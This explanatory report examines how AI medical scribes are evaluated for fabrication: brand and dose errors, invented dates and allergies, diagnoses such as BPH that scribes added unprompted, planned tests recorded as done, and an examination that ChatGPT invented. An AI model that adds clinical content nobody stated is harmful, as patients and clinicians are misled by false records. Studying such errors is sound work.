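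The brand also matters for beclometasone inhalers and lithium. According to the Specialist Pharmacy Service, Qvar and Kelhale inhalers are more potent than Clenil Modulite and Soprobec, although all four contain beclometasone. It also warns that lithium preparations vary widely in how much of the drug reaches the blood, so changing the preparation requires the same precautions as starting treatment. The definition in *RxScribe Bench*, which accepts different salts of the same active ingredient, would be too loose for a note about lithium.

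All this guidance concerns prescribing and dispensing, not clinical notes. If a patient mentions in passing that a relative takes Prograf, recording "tacrolimus" does no harm. But if the same substitution appears in a transplant patient's medication list, another doctor may use the entry to write the next prescription.

An evaluator does not have to work out the exceptions from scratch. The NHS dictionary of medicines and devices already marks some generic entries with a warning, and NHSBSA's *VMP Prescribing Status Update for Oral Tacrolimus Concepts* (2023) announced that tacrolimus entries would carry the flag "Caution – AMP level prescribing advised". AMP stands for actual medicinal product, meaning a particular supplier's version. A judge could accept brand and generic names as equivalent unless the dictionary has a flag of this kind. Flagged drugs would need more careful verdicts:

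- If the source has Advagraf and the note has tacrolimus, the note has invented nothing but has lost the product, which the clinician should restore.
- If the source has only tacrolimus and the note has Advagraf, the note has invented the product.
- If the source has Advagraf and the note has Prograf, the note contradicts the source.

The floor would catch the invention and the contradiction. The first error is an omission, so an evaluator would have to look for it separately.

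### Doses and conversions

A daily dose combines three numbers:

daily dose = strength of one tablet × tablets per dose × doses per day

Fox and colleagues found a note that recorded the wrong dose of paracetamol. The clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day, adding that this was the full dose. That is up to 4,000 mg a day. The note recorded 500 mg up to four times a day, or up to 2,000 mg. A judge who only searched the transcript for "500 mg" would miss the error, because the clinician did mention that figure as the strength of a tablet. To catch it, the judge has to compare the whole instruction.

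If any of the three numbers has no source, an evaluator can't calculate the daily dose. In the sample consultation in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the patient takes ibuprofen "pretty much every day" and gives the dose as 400 mg, but nobody asks how many times a day they take it. The generated note has "daily use of ibuprofen 400 mg", which stays close to what the patient reported. "Ibuprofen 400 mg once daily" would add a frequency that nobody stated.

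The phrase "the usual dose" similarly leaves the amount unspecified. Adults commonly take either 200 mg or 400 mg of ibuprofen, so if a doctor recommends the usual dose, any number in the note is a guess. But "your usual dose" means the dose this patient already takes, so the note can include it if the source facts contain a chart that lists it.

Even correct arithmetic can change what an entry means. The Northern Ireland Formulary's *4.8 Antiepileptic drugs* advises prescribers to consider moving some patients from two 100 mg tablets of lamotrigine to one 200 mg tablet. The dose stays the same, so "lamotrigine 200 mg" is a fair restatement of two 100 mg tablets, but "one 200 mg tablet" is not, because the patient may not have that tablet. The formulary also limits the switch to patients whose seizures are controlled on an established dose, so making it is a clinical decision rather than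 a conversion.

Converting an insulin dose to account for the product's strength may be a mistake. Some brands come in two strengths, such as 100 and 200 units per millilitre. A patient who needs 40 units injects 0.4 ml of the weaker solution or 0.2 ml of the stronger one, but the dose is still 40 units, and the pen displays it in units. A note that changed 40 units to 20 because the insulin was twice as strong would halve the dose. The European Medicines Agency's *Risk minimisation strategy for high-strength and fixed-combination insulin products* (2015) lists unnecessary recalculation among the errors that manufacturers should guard against.

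The agency makes an exception for products that are not bioequivalent, meaning the body absorbs them differently. Its example is Toujeo, a brand of insulin glargine at 300 units per millilitre. A patient can switch to Toujeo at the same number of units but may then need a different dose to control blood sugar. Writing "insulin glargine" for "Toujeo" would leave out the detail the next prescriber needs to know to watch for this. The Specialist Pharmacy Service considers even the brand name insufficient for insulin brands that come in several strengths or devices.

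An abbreviation can also be riskier than the word it stands for. The European Medicines Agency recommends writing "units" in full because a reader can mistake "4U" for "40". An evaluator would still call "U" and "units" equivalent, because "U" is a standard abbreviation.

A tenfold error in an insulin dose can be fatal. ECRI describes the death of a patient whose dictated note listed 80 units of insulin instead of 8. Speech recognition software introduced the error, which went with the patient from the hospital to a rehabilitation facility. An AI-written note that repeated such a mistake from a transcript would match its source, but a check for unusually large doses might catch it.

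### Frequencies, durations and dates

"BID" and "twice a day" mean the same thing, and "every 12 hours" is usually close enough. The interval matters more for drugs such as modified-release morphine, which comes in 12-hour and 24-hour versions, according to the Specialist Pharmacy Service. If a doctor prescribes it without a frequency and the AI writes "twice a day", the note also implies that the patient should get the 12-hour version.

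Some dosing schedules can't be written as a single frequency. A patient coming off a steroid may step down to a smaller dose every few days, and each step has its own dose and duration. Clinicians in the study by Dai and colleagues complained that the scribe's tapering instructions lacked detail. Leaving out a step is an omission, but a scribe that fills in missing steps from a standard tapering schedule breaches the floor.

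"Duration" in the floor could mean the length of a treatment or how long a symptom has lasted. It is safer to include both, because an invented onset can mislead a doctor as much as an invented course of tablets. This broader reading also covers the patient's own use of a drug. The note in *Beyond Literal Summarization* has "approximately 6 months" of ibuprofen, which matches the patient's "about six months". In the same note, fifteen years of smoking become "15 pack-year history", a figure that also depends on how many packs the patient smoked a day.

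Dates raise the same problem of precision. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, a patient said that a pain had started "yesterday", and one product recorded the onset as August 9, 2026, counting back from the day the researchers ran the consultation. If the source facts put the visit on August 10, the August 9 onset is as well supported as 1 g for two 500 mg tablets.

An approximate time stays approximate when a date is calculated from it. "About three weeks ago" does not support "July 20", even if July 20 was exactly three weeks before the visit. A note could give "around July 20" or keep the patient's words. In another audited note, "last December" became December 2025. For a visit in August 2026 that would normally be reasonable, but this patient's stated age contradicted the year. An evaluator should therefore check a calculated date against the rest of the conversation.

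Fox and colleagues verified 44 findings in which a relative time had been turned into a calendar date, amounting to about 20 distinct errors. The AI panel that checked the findings rated only two of the 44 as highly important, but 12 were critical under the audit's separate clinical rubric, meaning they could plausibly change care or safety. An evaluator could record all of these errors as breaches and grade their severity separately.

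### Allergies

The floor does not list allergies. In the chest-pain consultation where the patient's answer was inaudible, the note recorded an aspirin allergy. The medication clause could cover that entry because it arguably names a specific medication without a source. If the note had instead recorded "no known allergies", the clause would not clearly apply because the entry names no drug, but it could be just as dangerous for a patient who has an allergy.

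An evaluator can avoid the problem by separating three cases: the patient has an allergy, the patient reports none, or the consultation does not establish either. An inaudible reply belongs in the third case, and the scribe should record that the clinician asked and that the answer needs checking.

Errors in allergy and medication lists were the largest group of failures in the audit. Fox and colleagues estimate about 47 distinct errors of this kind, in 33 of the 142 consultations. The group includes omissions as well as inventions.

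Speech recognition errors can also cause the wrong drug to be listed as an allergy. ECRI cites a case in which a clinician dictated "sulfa" followed by the command "next", and the software recorded an allergy to Xopenex, an asthma drug, instead of the patient's real allergy to sulfa.

### Values from the chart or the label

A drug or dose can have a legitimate source even if the patient never mentions it. In the sample consultation in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the doctor reads aloud from the record that the patient takes ibuprofen for a bad knee and has hypertension, so both facts are in the transcript.

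If the doctor and patient agree to continue a drug unchanged, the note can take the dose from a chart in the source facts, even if nobody reads the chart aloud. This doesn't extend to new prescriptions. If the chart shows that the patient took omeprazole 20 mg three years ago and the doctor now starts "a proton pump inhibitor", the old entry doesn't establish which drug or dose the doctor has chosen.

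The label on a medicine box can also be a source, but an ordinary scribe can't see it. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested one that could. Ten pharmacists acted out medication interviews in pairs, and one in each pair wore smart glasses that recorded video. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then filled in a form with the patient's details and each medicine's name, strength and dosage form, directions, reason for use and relevant notes. The researchers used 10 interviews to develop the prompts and 100 to test them, and checked the results against a reference that pharmacists had prepared.

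With video, the scribe made 46 errors in 2,160 data points. It entered wrong information in 36 cases and marked available information as missing in the other 10. The researchers also ran the same recordings without the video.

| Field | Data points | Wrong with video | Missing with video | Correct with video | Correct with audio only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient details, including allergies | 300 | 11 | 1 | 96% | 91% |
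| Medication name | 372 | 8 | 1 | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 372 | 8 | 2 | 97% | 28% |
| Directions | 372 | 2 | 1 | 99% | 91% |
| Reason for use | 372 | 2 | 2 | 99% | 99% |
| Clinical notes | 372 | 5 | 3 | 98% | 99% |
| Total | 2,160 | 36 | 10 | 98% | 81% |

Although its accuracy was 98%, the scribe averaged almost one error for every two interviews because each interview involved several medicines. Many of the errors would be hard to spot without the label. The scribe recorded a 145 mg tablet as 160 mg, and replaced the combination product dutasteride/tamsulosin with solifenacin/tamsulosin. Combination products accounted for 10 of the 16 wrong entries for name, strength or form. The scribe also recorded a medicine to take "when required" as one or two tablets at night, and a prawn allergy as no known allergies.

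Most of the 36 wrong entries would violate the safety floor. Twenty-one concerned a drug's name, strength, form, directions or duration of use. Nine wrong dates of birth and the prawn allergy would count as contradictions, since the floor covers any detail that conflicts with a stated fact.

Most of the scribe's errors in strength and form were gaps rather than inventions. Without video, accuracy in that field dropped to 28%, with 267 errors, but the scribe entered wrong information only 52 times across the entire form. At least 215 of the 267 errors were therefore gaps, which are safer than wrong entries when nobody reads a label aloud. The floor treats only a wrong strength as a breach, whereas Menz and colleagues count a blank and a wrong strength equally as errors, so a developer who optimized only for their overall accuracy score would have no reason to preserve the scribe's tendency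 to leave gaps.

The interview conditions favored the camera. The pharmacists worked in quiet, well-lit rooms, mostly discussed common medicines, and had the packages in front of them, with newly printed labels. If patients left their tablets at home, the scribe would have less to read, and the strength would have to come from the chart or be left blank.

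## Diagnoses: when an inference becomes an invention

If nobody states a tablet's strength, a scribe should leave the field blank. The safety floor is more lenient about diagnoses, rejecting only "a diagnosis neither stated nor inferable from the symptom picture".

| | The facts support it | The facts do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician named it | Accepted | Accepted |
| Nobody named it | Accepted as an inference | Error |

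A doctor who diagnoses shingles on little evidence may be wrong, but a note that records the diagnosis is still an accurate record of the visit. The safety floor is used to check whether the note matches the consultation, not whether the doctor's diagnosis was correct.

The exception for unspoken diagnoses reflects how doctors talk to patients. A doctor may explain which tablets to take and when to come back without naming the condition. *Beyond Literal Summarization* calls it "standard and necessary" to document a working diagnosis in such cases.

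### What counts as stated or inferable

The clause doesn't specify who has to state the diagnosis. Patients often suggest their own, as in "I think it's my gallbladder", and doctors mention diseases to rule them out. A judge that only searches the transcript for the disease's name would count both as stated. An evaluator should accept a diagnosis as stated only if the clinician adopted it or the patient reported an existing one, such as asthma since childhood.

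"Symptom picture" is also loose. *Beyond Literal Summarization* justifies a diagnosis of peptic ulcer, which the doctor never named, with the symptoms, the patient's use of ibuprofen, a family history of ulcers and the doctor's order for a test for *H. pylori*, a bacterium that causes ulcers. The test order is weaker evidence than it looks, because it shows that the doctor considered an infection possible, but a doctor who was already sure would have had less reason to test. A long-standing prescription is usually stronger evidence of a diagnosis, because somebody must have had a reason to start it.

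The paper gives examples of acceptable inferences but no threshold. Counting the facts that fit a diagnosis can mislead. Suppose a 68-year-old man gets up several times a night to urinate and has a weak stream. Both facts fit benign prostatic hyperplasia (BPH), a non-cancerous enlargement of the prostate that is common at his age. But an overactive bladder could explain the nighttime urination, a narrowed urethra could explain the weak stream, and prostate cancer could cause both.

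Bayes' rule shows why facts that fit several diseases add little. For two competing diagnoses, A and B:

odds of A over B after the facts = odds before × P(facts | A) / P(facts | B)

If A and B produce a symptom equally often, the fraction equals 1, and the odds stay the same even with three such symptoms. Describing the same symptom twice doesn't add evidence either, and "a weak stream" and "it takes me ages to finish" describe much the same symptom. A single fact that is four times as common with A as with B would turn even odds into 4 to 1, which is an 80% chance of A if there are no other candidates.

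Evaluators will rarely have these probabilities, but they can name the most plausible alternative and look for a fact that would be surprising if that alternative were true. If they can't find one, the diagnosis is at best a possibility.

Evidence that makes BPH 80% likely would justify writing "likely BPH". If notes stated BPH as a fact on that evidence, one in five would be wrong. The same facts can therefore support a cautious diagnosis but not a firm one, so the evaluator has to judge the wording as well as the disease.

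Another test is whether most clinicians would reach the same conclusion. The fairest method is to give several of them the transcript without the note and ask each to write an assessment, because a clinician who has already read "BPH" may accept it because it sounds right, even if they wouldn't have written it themselves. The evaluator should also report how the clinicians split, since one reviewer's opinion may not be typical.

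### Past illnesses and relatives' illnesses

The symptoms a patient describes are evidence for a current diagnosis that explains them, but they are almost no evidence about the patient's relatives. Stomach pain doesn't reveal whether a parent had bowel cancer, and nobody can know that without asking. *Beyond Literal Summarization* rejects an invented family history of colorectal cancer because it has "no inferential path from any stated fact".

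An invented past illness is usually an error for the same reason, though a past treatment can sometimes justify inferring one. A patient who mentions having chemotherapy ten years ago has almost certainly had cancer. The note could include "previous cancer", but "previous breast cancer" would need another source. If the patient also mentions a mastectomy, breast cancer becomes much more likely.

A scribe can also record a real illness under the wrong relative. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, a scribe wrote that the patient's mother had a cancer that the transcript attributed to the maternal grandmother. The audit's 18 verified findings of this type all came from that one consultation and one product, so they don't show how common the mistake is. It matters because doctors generally give a parent's cancer more weight than a grandparent's when they estimate inherited risk.

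### When "possibly" becomes "is"

Suppose a doctor looks at a faint rash and tells the patient, "It could be shingles, so let's see how it looks in two days." If the scribe then writes "Shingles" in the note, it has recorded a possible diagnosis as a definite one.

The floor handles this badly because a judge that looks for the diagnosis in the transcript will find the word "shingles" and may accept the claim as stated. The clause on contradictions may not catch it either, because "it is shingles" doesn't strictly conflict with "it could be shingles". *Beyond Literal Summarization* contains a similar slip. Its table of tiers gives "Likely PUD" (peptic ulcer disease) as an acceptable inference, but the sample note drops "likely", and the inference-aware judge still accepted the diagnosis.

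Reviewers also find this kind of error hard to confirm. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, an AI model searched the notes for plans or possibilities written as done or definite, and a panel of AI reviewers checked the 552 candidates it found. The panel was told to reject any finding it could defensibly refute. It upheld 25 (4.5%), the lowest share of any category, compared with 37 of 115 (32.2%) for wrong doses and measurements. Fox and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that reviewers could check a number against the transcript but had to judge how definite a claim should have been.

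The 4.5% is a share of suspected errors, so it doesn't show that scribes rarely record uncertain statements as certain. It also isn't specific to diagnoses. When the researchers grouped all the upheld findings, the two groups involving this kind of error concerned tests that had not yet happened and treatment options recorded as issued. The audit therefore provides little direct evidence on how often a scribe records a possible diagnosis as a firm one.

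An evaluator can check whether a note overstates a diagnosis by comparing its certainty with the clinician's. If the clinician called shingles possible, the note can call it possible. If the clinician listed three candidates, the note shouldn't keep one and drop the others. If nobody named a diagnosis, there is no stated certainty to compare against, so the safest course is to treat a firm diagnosis as an error unless the evidence leaves no plausible alternative. For example, the note can record type 1 diabetes when a patient is continuing insulin for "my type 1", but it shouldn't give a firm diagnosis based on a weak urine stream, which has several plausible causes.

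A qualifier can also disappear after the note is finished. Some scribes copy information from a consultation into structured fields such as the problem list, which summarizes a patient's conditions in the electronic record. If the field has room only for a disease name, "likely BPH" becomes "BPH", and a reader of the list can't tell that the original diagnosis was tentative.

### The prostate diagnosis that four scribes added

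*Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* (Draper, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case of software adding a diagnosis. Actors in Bristol performed eight consultations from briefs that clinicians had helped write, and the researchers gave the same recordings to seven commercial scribes between August 2024 and January 2025. They left the products on their default settings with a standard SOAP template and compared each note with a transcript that a person had checked.

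Four of the seven products each suggested one diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed, all in the consultation about a prostate problem. The diagnosis was typically benign prostatic hyperplasia (BPH), which the clinician never mentioned. The researchers reported no such suggestion in the other 52 notes, and no product suggested a specific test.

Whether these notes breached the floor depends on what the patient had reported and how the scribes worded the diagnosis. If the consultation resembled the example of the 68-year-old, "possible BPH" would probably pass, but "BPH" on its own probably shouldn't. The firm version is riskier because the "B" stands for "benign", so a later reader may assume that somebody has ruled out cancer.

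The four similar suggestions are weak evidence that most clinicians would have agreed, because products built on similar language models may all tend to supply the most common explanation, and three of the seven added nothing. A panel of doctors who had read only the transcript would provide better evidence.

Scribes may also be less accurate when the clinician is uncertain. The products made a median of five errors per note in a consultation about a rash, where the diagnosis was unclear and the patient needed more tests, compared with zero for a headache that the clinician had diagnosed with confidence. Draper and colleagues suggest this difference in certainty as one possible cause, along with the terminology and the amount of clinical detail. Most errors in the study were omissions, so the comparison can't show that uncertainty leads scribes to invent diagnoses.

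### Empty assessments and judgements nobody made

An evaluator who rejected every unspoken diagnosis would avoid the BPH problem, but could push developers towards the incomplete notes that *Beyond Literal Summarization* warns about. The audit by Fox and colleagues includes such a note. A clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, and the note included the resulting advice but no diagnosis. A later reader would see what the patient should do without knowing why. The researchers verified 53 findings of this type, amounting to about 32 distinct errors in 22 consultations, and the panel rated all but one as highly important. They all came from one product, so Fox and colleagues attribute them to its note format. Clinicians had stated these diagnoses aloud, so even a literal evaluator would have accepted them. The audit therefore illustrates the harm of omitting a diagnosis,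 but it doesn't show that strict evaluation causes omissions.

The opposing argument is about who does the reasoning. A doctor who writes "peptic ulcer disease" in a note is recording a conclusion they have reached, while an AI scribe that writes it is predicting what the doctor would conclude. The facts may support the diagnosis equally well in both cases, but in the second, the doctor may not have reached that conclusion.

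Doctors sometimes leave out a diagnosis on purpose. For example, a woman whose husband died three weeks ago is sleeping badly, has lost her appetite and cries most days. Those facts could support a diagnosis of depression, but a doctor who talks with her about grief and arranges another visit may have decided that the label would be premature. A note that lists "depression" would then record a diagnosis the doctor chose not to make yet, and the transcript might contain nothing that directly contradicts it.

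The doctor can still delete the word before signing, but this safeguard is weaker when the diagnosis is plausible, since a tired reader is more likely to notice "malaria" than "depression" in this patient's note. A signature makes the doctor responsible for the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that they had reached it before reading the draft. *Beyond Literal Summarization* warns that an unsupported diagnosis can spread through the medical record and lead to dangerous decisions, although it gives no example.

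Much of the disagreement arises because evaluators use one verdict to judge both whether the scribe invented a diagnosis and whether the note can present it as the clinician's view. The first depends on whether the facts support the diagnosis, and the second on whether the clinician made it. If evaluators recorded the two answers separately, an unspoken but well-supported diagnosis would stay out of the hallucination rate, and a separate count would show how often the scribe had supplied a judgement for the clinician to confirm. Developers could also mark these diagnoses as suggestions in the draft, but that would make the product look more like a medical device.

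### When a diagnosis makes the scribe a medical device

Regulators in Australia and Britain also distinguish between recording a diagnosis and supplying one. Under guidance on digital scribes from Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), a product is likely to be a medical device if it "identifies, recommends or suggests diagnoses" or generates clinical conclusions. A product that only turns a conversation into a written record is not a medical device, provided it adds no clinical content beyond what the health professional explicitly stated.

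That wording is closer to the literal standard than to the inference-aware one. In the earlier metformin example, a lenient evaluator accepted "diabetes" although nobody had used the word. The TGA could count it as new clinical content. One such word probably wouldn't determine how the TGA treats the product, because the TGA considers what the product is for, including how a reasonable user would use it.

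The TGA's wording varies on whose statement counts. In the TGA presentation *Software and AI compliance and reforms*, Harradine (2026) describes a device as a scribe that generates diagnoses "not explicitly stated by the HCP [healthcare professional]". Another slide refers to information "not stated/discussed during a consultation". If a patient suggests gallstones and the doctor doesn't respond, a note that diagnoses gallstones would meet the first description but arguably not the second.

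Britain's regulator, the MHRA, published *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* on July 29, 2026. The guidance also starts from a product's intended purpose. A scribe that only summarises a consultation for the clinician to review is not a medical device. It can suggest clinical codes without becoming one, as long as it matches them to terms that somebody explicitly mentioned and does not deduce diagnoses from implicit information. A product that offers "generated insights" with suggested diagnoses is a device, even with an on-screen warning that the feature does not replace traditional diagnosis. Marketing can also make a product a device. In the MHRA's example, a plain summariser becomes one because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning".

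The new guidance changes the regulatory position of many British products. Under NHS England's earlier guidance, a scribe that used generative AI to summarise was probably a medical device. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *AI enabled ambient scribing in healthcare new guidance*, the same was true under previous MHRA guidance for software whose summaries go into a patient's electronic record. NHS England wrote to hospital trusts about the new guidance on the day it came out, in *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026).

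The regulators assess a product, whereas the floor assesses a single claim, so their verdicts can differ.

| What the scribe does | Diagnosis clause | Australia | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only records diagnoses the clinician named | Accepted | Not a device | Not a device |
| Offers its own diagnoses as a feature | Depends on the facts | Device | Device |
| Adds an unsupported diagnosis by mistake | Error | No separate rule for mistakes | Not a device for that reason alone |

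The British position on mistakes matters for cases like the added BPH. The MHRA accepts that generative AI may produce hallucinated information, and it doesn't automatically treat unintended output as giving the product a new purpose. But it expects manufacturers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose. A company that knew its scribe regularly added diagnoses would find it harder to call them unintended. If a company deliberately tuned its scribe to supply unspoken diagnoses because a lenient evaluation accepts them, it could improve its notes but also turn an administrative tool into a medical device.

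The TGA had heard complaints about added diagnoses well before it began enforcement. Its 2025 report, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*, noted that developers described their scribes as tools for summarising notes. Users, however, reported that the products "frequently propose diagnosis or treatment options" beyond those the clinician had identified, according to the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners' article *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*. "Frequently" reflects users' accounts, not a measured rate.

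The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety concerns* (2026) reported that a TGA official announced in August 2026 that the agency was moving to take compliance action against suppliers whose scribes operated as devices without approval. The TGA then published a review of 12 widely used scribes. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reported that eight had functions likely to make them medical devices, two needed further investigation and two were unlikely to be devices. The functions that make a scribe a device could include suggesting treatments or prioritising patients, so the review doesn't show that eight products add diagnoses to notes.

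A scribe that suggests diagnoses may not need to be on Australia's register of approved devices. The TGA exempts some software that only supports a health professional's decision, although the supplier must notify the agency and meet its safety requirements. To qualify, the scribe must not analyse information from another medical device and must show how it generated the recommendation. Showing this could also help a clinician apply the diagnosis clause. If a scribe suggested BPH and listed a weak urine stream and waking at night as its reasons, the doctor could see that neither symptom rules out cancer.

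## Procedures, tests and examinations that did not happen

Symptoms can't show that a test took place, even when they support a diagnosis that nobody named. Most doctors would want an ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, for a patient with chest pain, but the patient may still go home without one. The safety floor therefore rejects any "procedure or test not mentioned", even if it was likely.

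The word "mentioned" is the problem in this clause, because doctors also mention tests they still have to book, treatments the patient may turn down and examinations they can't do by telephone. A judge that searches a transcript for "ECG" will find the term whether the patient has had one or is still waiting for it.

### What the source must contain

An evaluator can avoid this problem by checking whether the event took place, and not only whether somebody brought it up.

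| The note records | The source must contain | Not enough |
|---|---|---|
| A procedure, such as an injection | Someone carrying it out or confirming that it took place | A condition the procedure usually treats |
| A completed test | Confirmation that it took place, or its result | A plan to book it |
| An order or prescription | The clinician's decision to go ahead | A list of options |
| An examination finding | The clinician examining or observing the patient and stating the finding | The patient's own description |

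These requirements apply to events during the visit. For a past procedure, the patient's account is enough, so "I had my knee replaced in 2019" supports "knee replacement, 2019" in the history.

"ECG performed", "ECG ordered" and "consider ECG" each need different evidence. It matters if a note lists a planned ECG as completed, and also if it lists a completed ECG as planned, because the patient may then have to repeat the test. The evaluator also has to read to the end of the discussion, or a splint that the clinician proposed and then withdrew could pass as treatment given.

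The note can use a different name for a test than the doctor did, as long as it refers to the same test. "Your three-month sugar test" supports "HbA1c", but "let's check your sugar" could also mean a finger-prick reading or a fasting glucose test. If the doctor says only "I'll send you for some blood tests", the note can record blood tests, but naming a specific test would be a guess.

### Plans and options recorded as events

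Fox and colleagues verified errors of all these kinds in their audit. The table shows the number of findings and how many were graded critical, the audit's most serious level. Several findings can describe the same error.

| What the note did | Findings | Consultations | Products | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded planned tests as done | 32 | 11 | 3 | 30 of 31 graded |
| Recorded options as prescriptions or orders | 14 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
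| Turned history from remote consultations into examination findings | 42 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| Entered unmeasured or corrupted values as vital signs | 13 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
| Added counseling that never took place, or denials of symptoms nobody asked about | 20 | 8 | 2 | 15 |

These figures are evidence that critical scribe errors occur in more than one product, but not that most scribe errors are critical, because the review process removed many minor errors before grading.

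In one consultation, the clinician intended to arrange an ECG with reception if a slot was free, but the note recorded the ECG as performed. A doctor who reads that note may not order one, and reception may never get the request. A careful reader might notice that the note gives no result and look for the tracing, but a busy one might assume that somebody would have written down anything abnormal.

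Recording an option as an order can also cause harm, as with the choice between two antibiotics that became two prescriptions. If the pharmacist dispenses both, the patient may take two drugs where the doctor intended one. Even if the patient takes only one, a doctor treating a later rash can't tell from the note which antibiotic to suspect. When the patient hasn't decided by the end of the visit, an accurate note records that the clinician offered both.

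A judge that checks only whether a test or drug was mentioned would miss both errors. The floor's separate clause on contradictions could cover the ECG error, since a test can't be both complete and waiting for a slot. It might not cover the antibiotics error, because a doctor could offer a choice and then prescribe both, so an evaluator needs to check what the doctor finally decided.

### Procedures and advice with no basis

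An invented procedure is the easiest case for the clause as written, because a search of the transcript finds no mention of it. Ontario's evaluation of AI scribes found invented referrals and blood tests. In a user survey by Dai and colleagues, which drew 428 responses from 279 physicians, some physicians complained of incorrect immunization records and fabricated billing details. The researchers don't report how many made each complaint, or whether the immunization errors involved vaccines that nobody gave or wrong details about real ones. A record of a vaccine that nobody gave could lead another clinic to skip a dose the patient needs.

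Advice is harder to classify because "procedure or test" doesn't obviously include it. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues examined, the clinician asked whether a previous doctor had discussed the risks of aspirin, and the note recorded that the clinician had given this advice during the visit. But advice is something a clinician does, and a later reader of the note has reason to believe that the patient has heard the warning. An evaluator can treat recorded advice like a recorded injection and count it as an error if nobody gave it.

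### Examinations nobody carried out

The 42 findings in the table come from ten remote consultations, and the transcripts show that no examination took place in any of them. Two of the three products still recorded the patient's history as examination findings. In one telephone call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note included a physical examination section describing the rash.

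The 42 findings amount to roughly 13 distinct errors. Fox and colleagues report a count, not a rate, because they had no reliable label for which of their other consultations were remote. The scribes may have handled many telephone calls correctly.

The description of the rash could be accurate word for word and still be an error if it is in the wrong part of the note. "Patient describes a red, itchy rash on the forearm" belongs in the Subjective part. Moving the description to the Objective part presents it as a clinician's finding, and the next doctor may rule out a dangerous rash because of an inspection that never happened. A clinician can hear some findings by telephone, such as a hoarse voice or a patient too breathless to finish a sentence, and can observe more on a video call. If the source facts include the type of appointment, an evaluator can at least reject any telephone finding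 that required touch or a stethoscope.

Measurements reported by patients can also be recorded as if the clinic had taken them. One patient reported a home temperature of 37°C, but the note listed it under vital signs as an observed 13.7°C. Few readers would believe 13.7°C, but a correctly copied 37°C in the same place would look like a reading taken by the clinic. Writing "37°C at home, reported by the patient" would keep both the number and its source. Another patient recalled an HbA1c of about 7.7%, and the note recorded a definite 7.0%. Since 7% is a common treatment target, the error could make a patient whose blood sugar is too high look well controlled.

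An invented normal finding is especially hard to notice. Report on Medicare Compliance's *In Paradox, Ambient AI May Bring Humanity Back to Patient Encounters* (2026) describes a test by Colleen Dennis, director of compliance at Children's Hospital Colorado. Dennis typed brief notes about a patient with headaches into ChatGPT and asked it to refine them. The new version included a neurological examination that Dennis had not recorded, with the patient alert and oriented and cranial nerves II to XII intact. These nerves control functions such as eye movement and facial expression, and doctors check them when looking for a serious cause of headache. A doctor who later found a drooping face might wrongly conclude that it was new, because the earlier note described normal nerves.

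Dennis then gave Claude a different set of notes and asked it to "review and make more readable". This time the findings stayed nearly the same. "Lungs clear" became "lungs clear to auscultation", meaning that the doctor had listened with a stethoscope, which is how doctors normally reach that finding. Dennis blamed the word "refine" for the first result, but each tool was tried only once, on different notes, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from that of the model. Neither tool was listening to a consultation, so the test is also weak evidence of how often ambient scribes do this.

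Before AI scribes existed, doctors were already recording examinations they hadn't done. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) describes how its author sent his wife to a surgeon about a hernia after childbirth. The surgeon's note recorded a complete physical examination, including a breast examination, but the surgeon had only asked her to lift her shirt. The commentary warns doctors to delete the parts of a template that don't apply. UTHealth Houston also describes the examination section in AI drafts as "often templated", and lists automatically generated examinations among its top compliance risks.

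### Examinations nobody described aloud

An AI scribe can also miss part of an examination that did happen. Maxim Topaz pointed out in The Hospitalist that findings the clinician notices but doesn't say aloud are underrepresented in AI-written notes. If the scribe adds a normal finding anyway, it may be right, but nobody can confirm it from the transcript.

The conversation often supports only part of a finding. If a doctor says "deep breath in, and again", then changes the subject, the transcript supports "chest examined" but not "lungs clear". If the doctor adds "your lungs sound clear", the transcript supports both.

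In the sample consultation published with *Beyond Literal Summarization*, the doctor tells the patient during the examination where the stomach is tender and that there is "no guarding, no rigidity", so an evaluator can check those entries in the note. When a doctor prefers not to speak during an examination, the scribe can leave the findings blank. The doctor then has to spend extra time filling them in, because nobody else knows what they were.

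### Billing for what the note records

In the United States, a false entry can also support a false bill. *Medicare Fraud & Abuse*, a course from the federal agency that runs Medicare (CMS), gives examples of fraud that include knowingly billing for services not provided and knowingly altering medical records to get a higher payment. The course classes mistakes such as incorrect coding separately, as errors. A maxim in the Medical Economics commentary, "If it wasn't done, but was recorded, it's fraud", is therefore too broad, because an accidental entry isn't Medicare fraud by itself, and neither is an entry that no one uses to claim payment.

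Under the False Claims Act, however, "knowingly" covers deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of whether a claim is true, as well as deliberate lies, and the government doesn't have to prove intent to defraud. CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* treats a doctor's signature on a scribe's entry as authenticating both the document and the care provided. A doctor who repeatedly signs AI drafts unread could find it hard to call an invented examination an honest mistake. UTHealth Houston warns that an auditor can see rapid sign-off in the record's metadata.

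An invented test order can affect the bill more than an invented examination. For US office visits, the payment level depends on the time spent or the complexity of the doctor's decisions, and ordered tests can count towards that complexity. The extent of the physical examination has not affected the payment level since 2021. UTHealth Houston lists inflated decision-making and examinations that nobody performed as separate risks.

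The Department of Justice has sued over software that allegedly wrote false clinical text. Its *Complaint* (2025) against Vohra Wound Physicians, a company that treats wounds in nursing homes, alleges that the company's record system billed every debridement (the removal of dead tissue from a wound) as the more expensive surgical kind. The system also allegedly inserted phrases such as "with clean surgical technique", which read like the physician's own observations but didn't come from anything the physician had entered. The company and its owner settled in November 2025 without any finding of liability, according to the department's *Vohra Wound Physicians and its Owner Agree to Pay $45M*.

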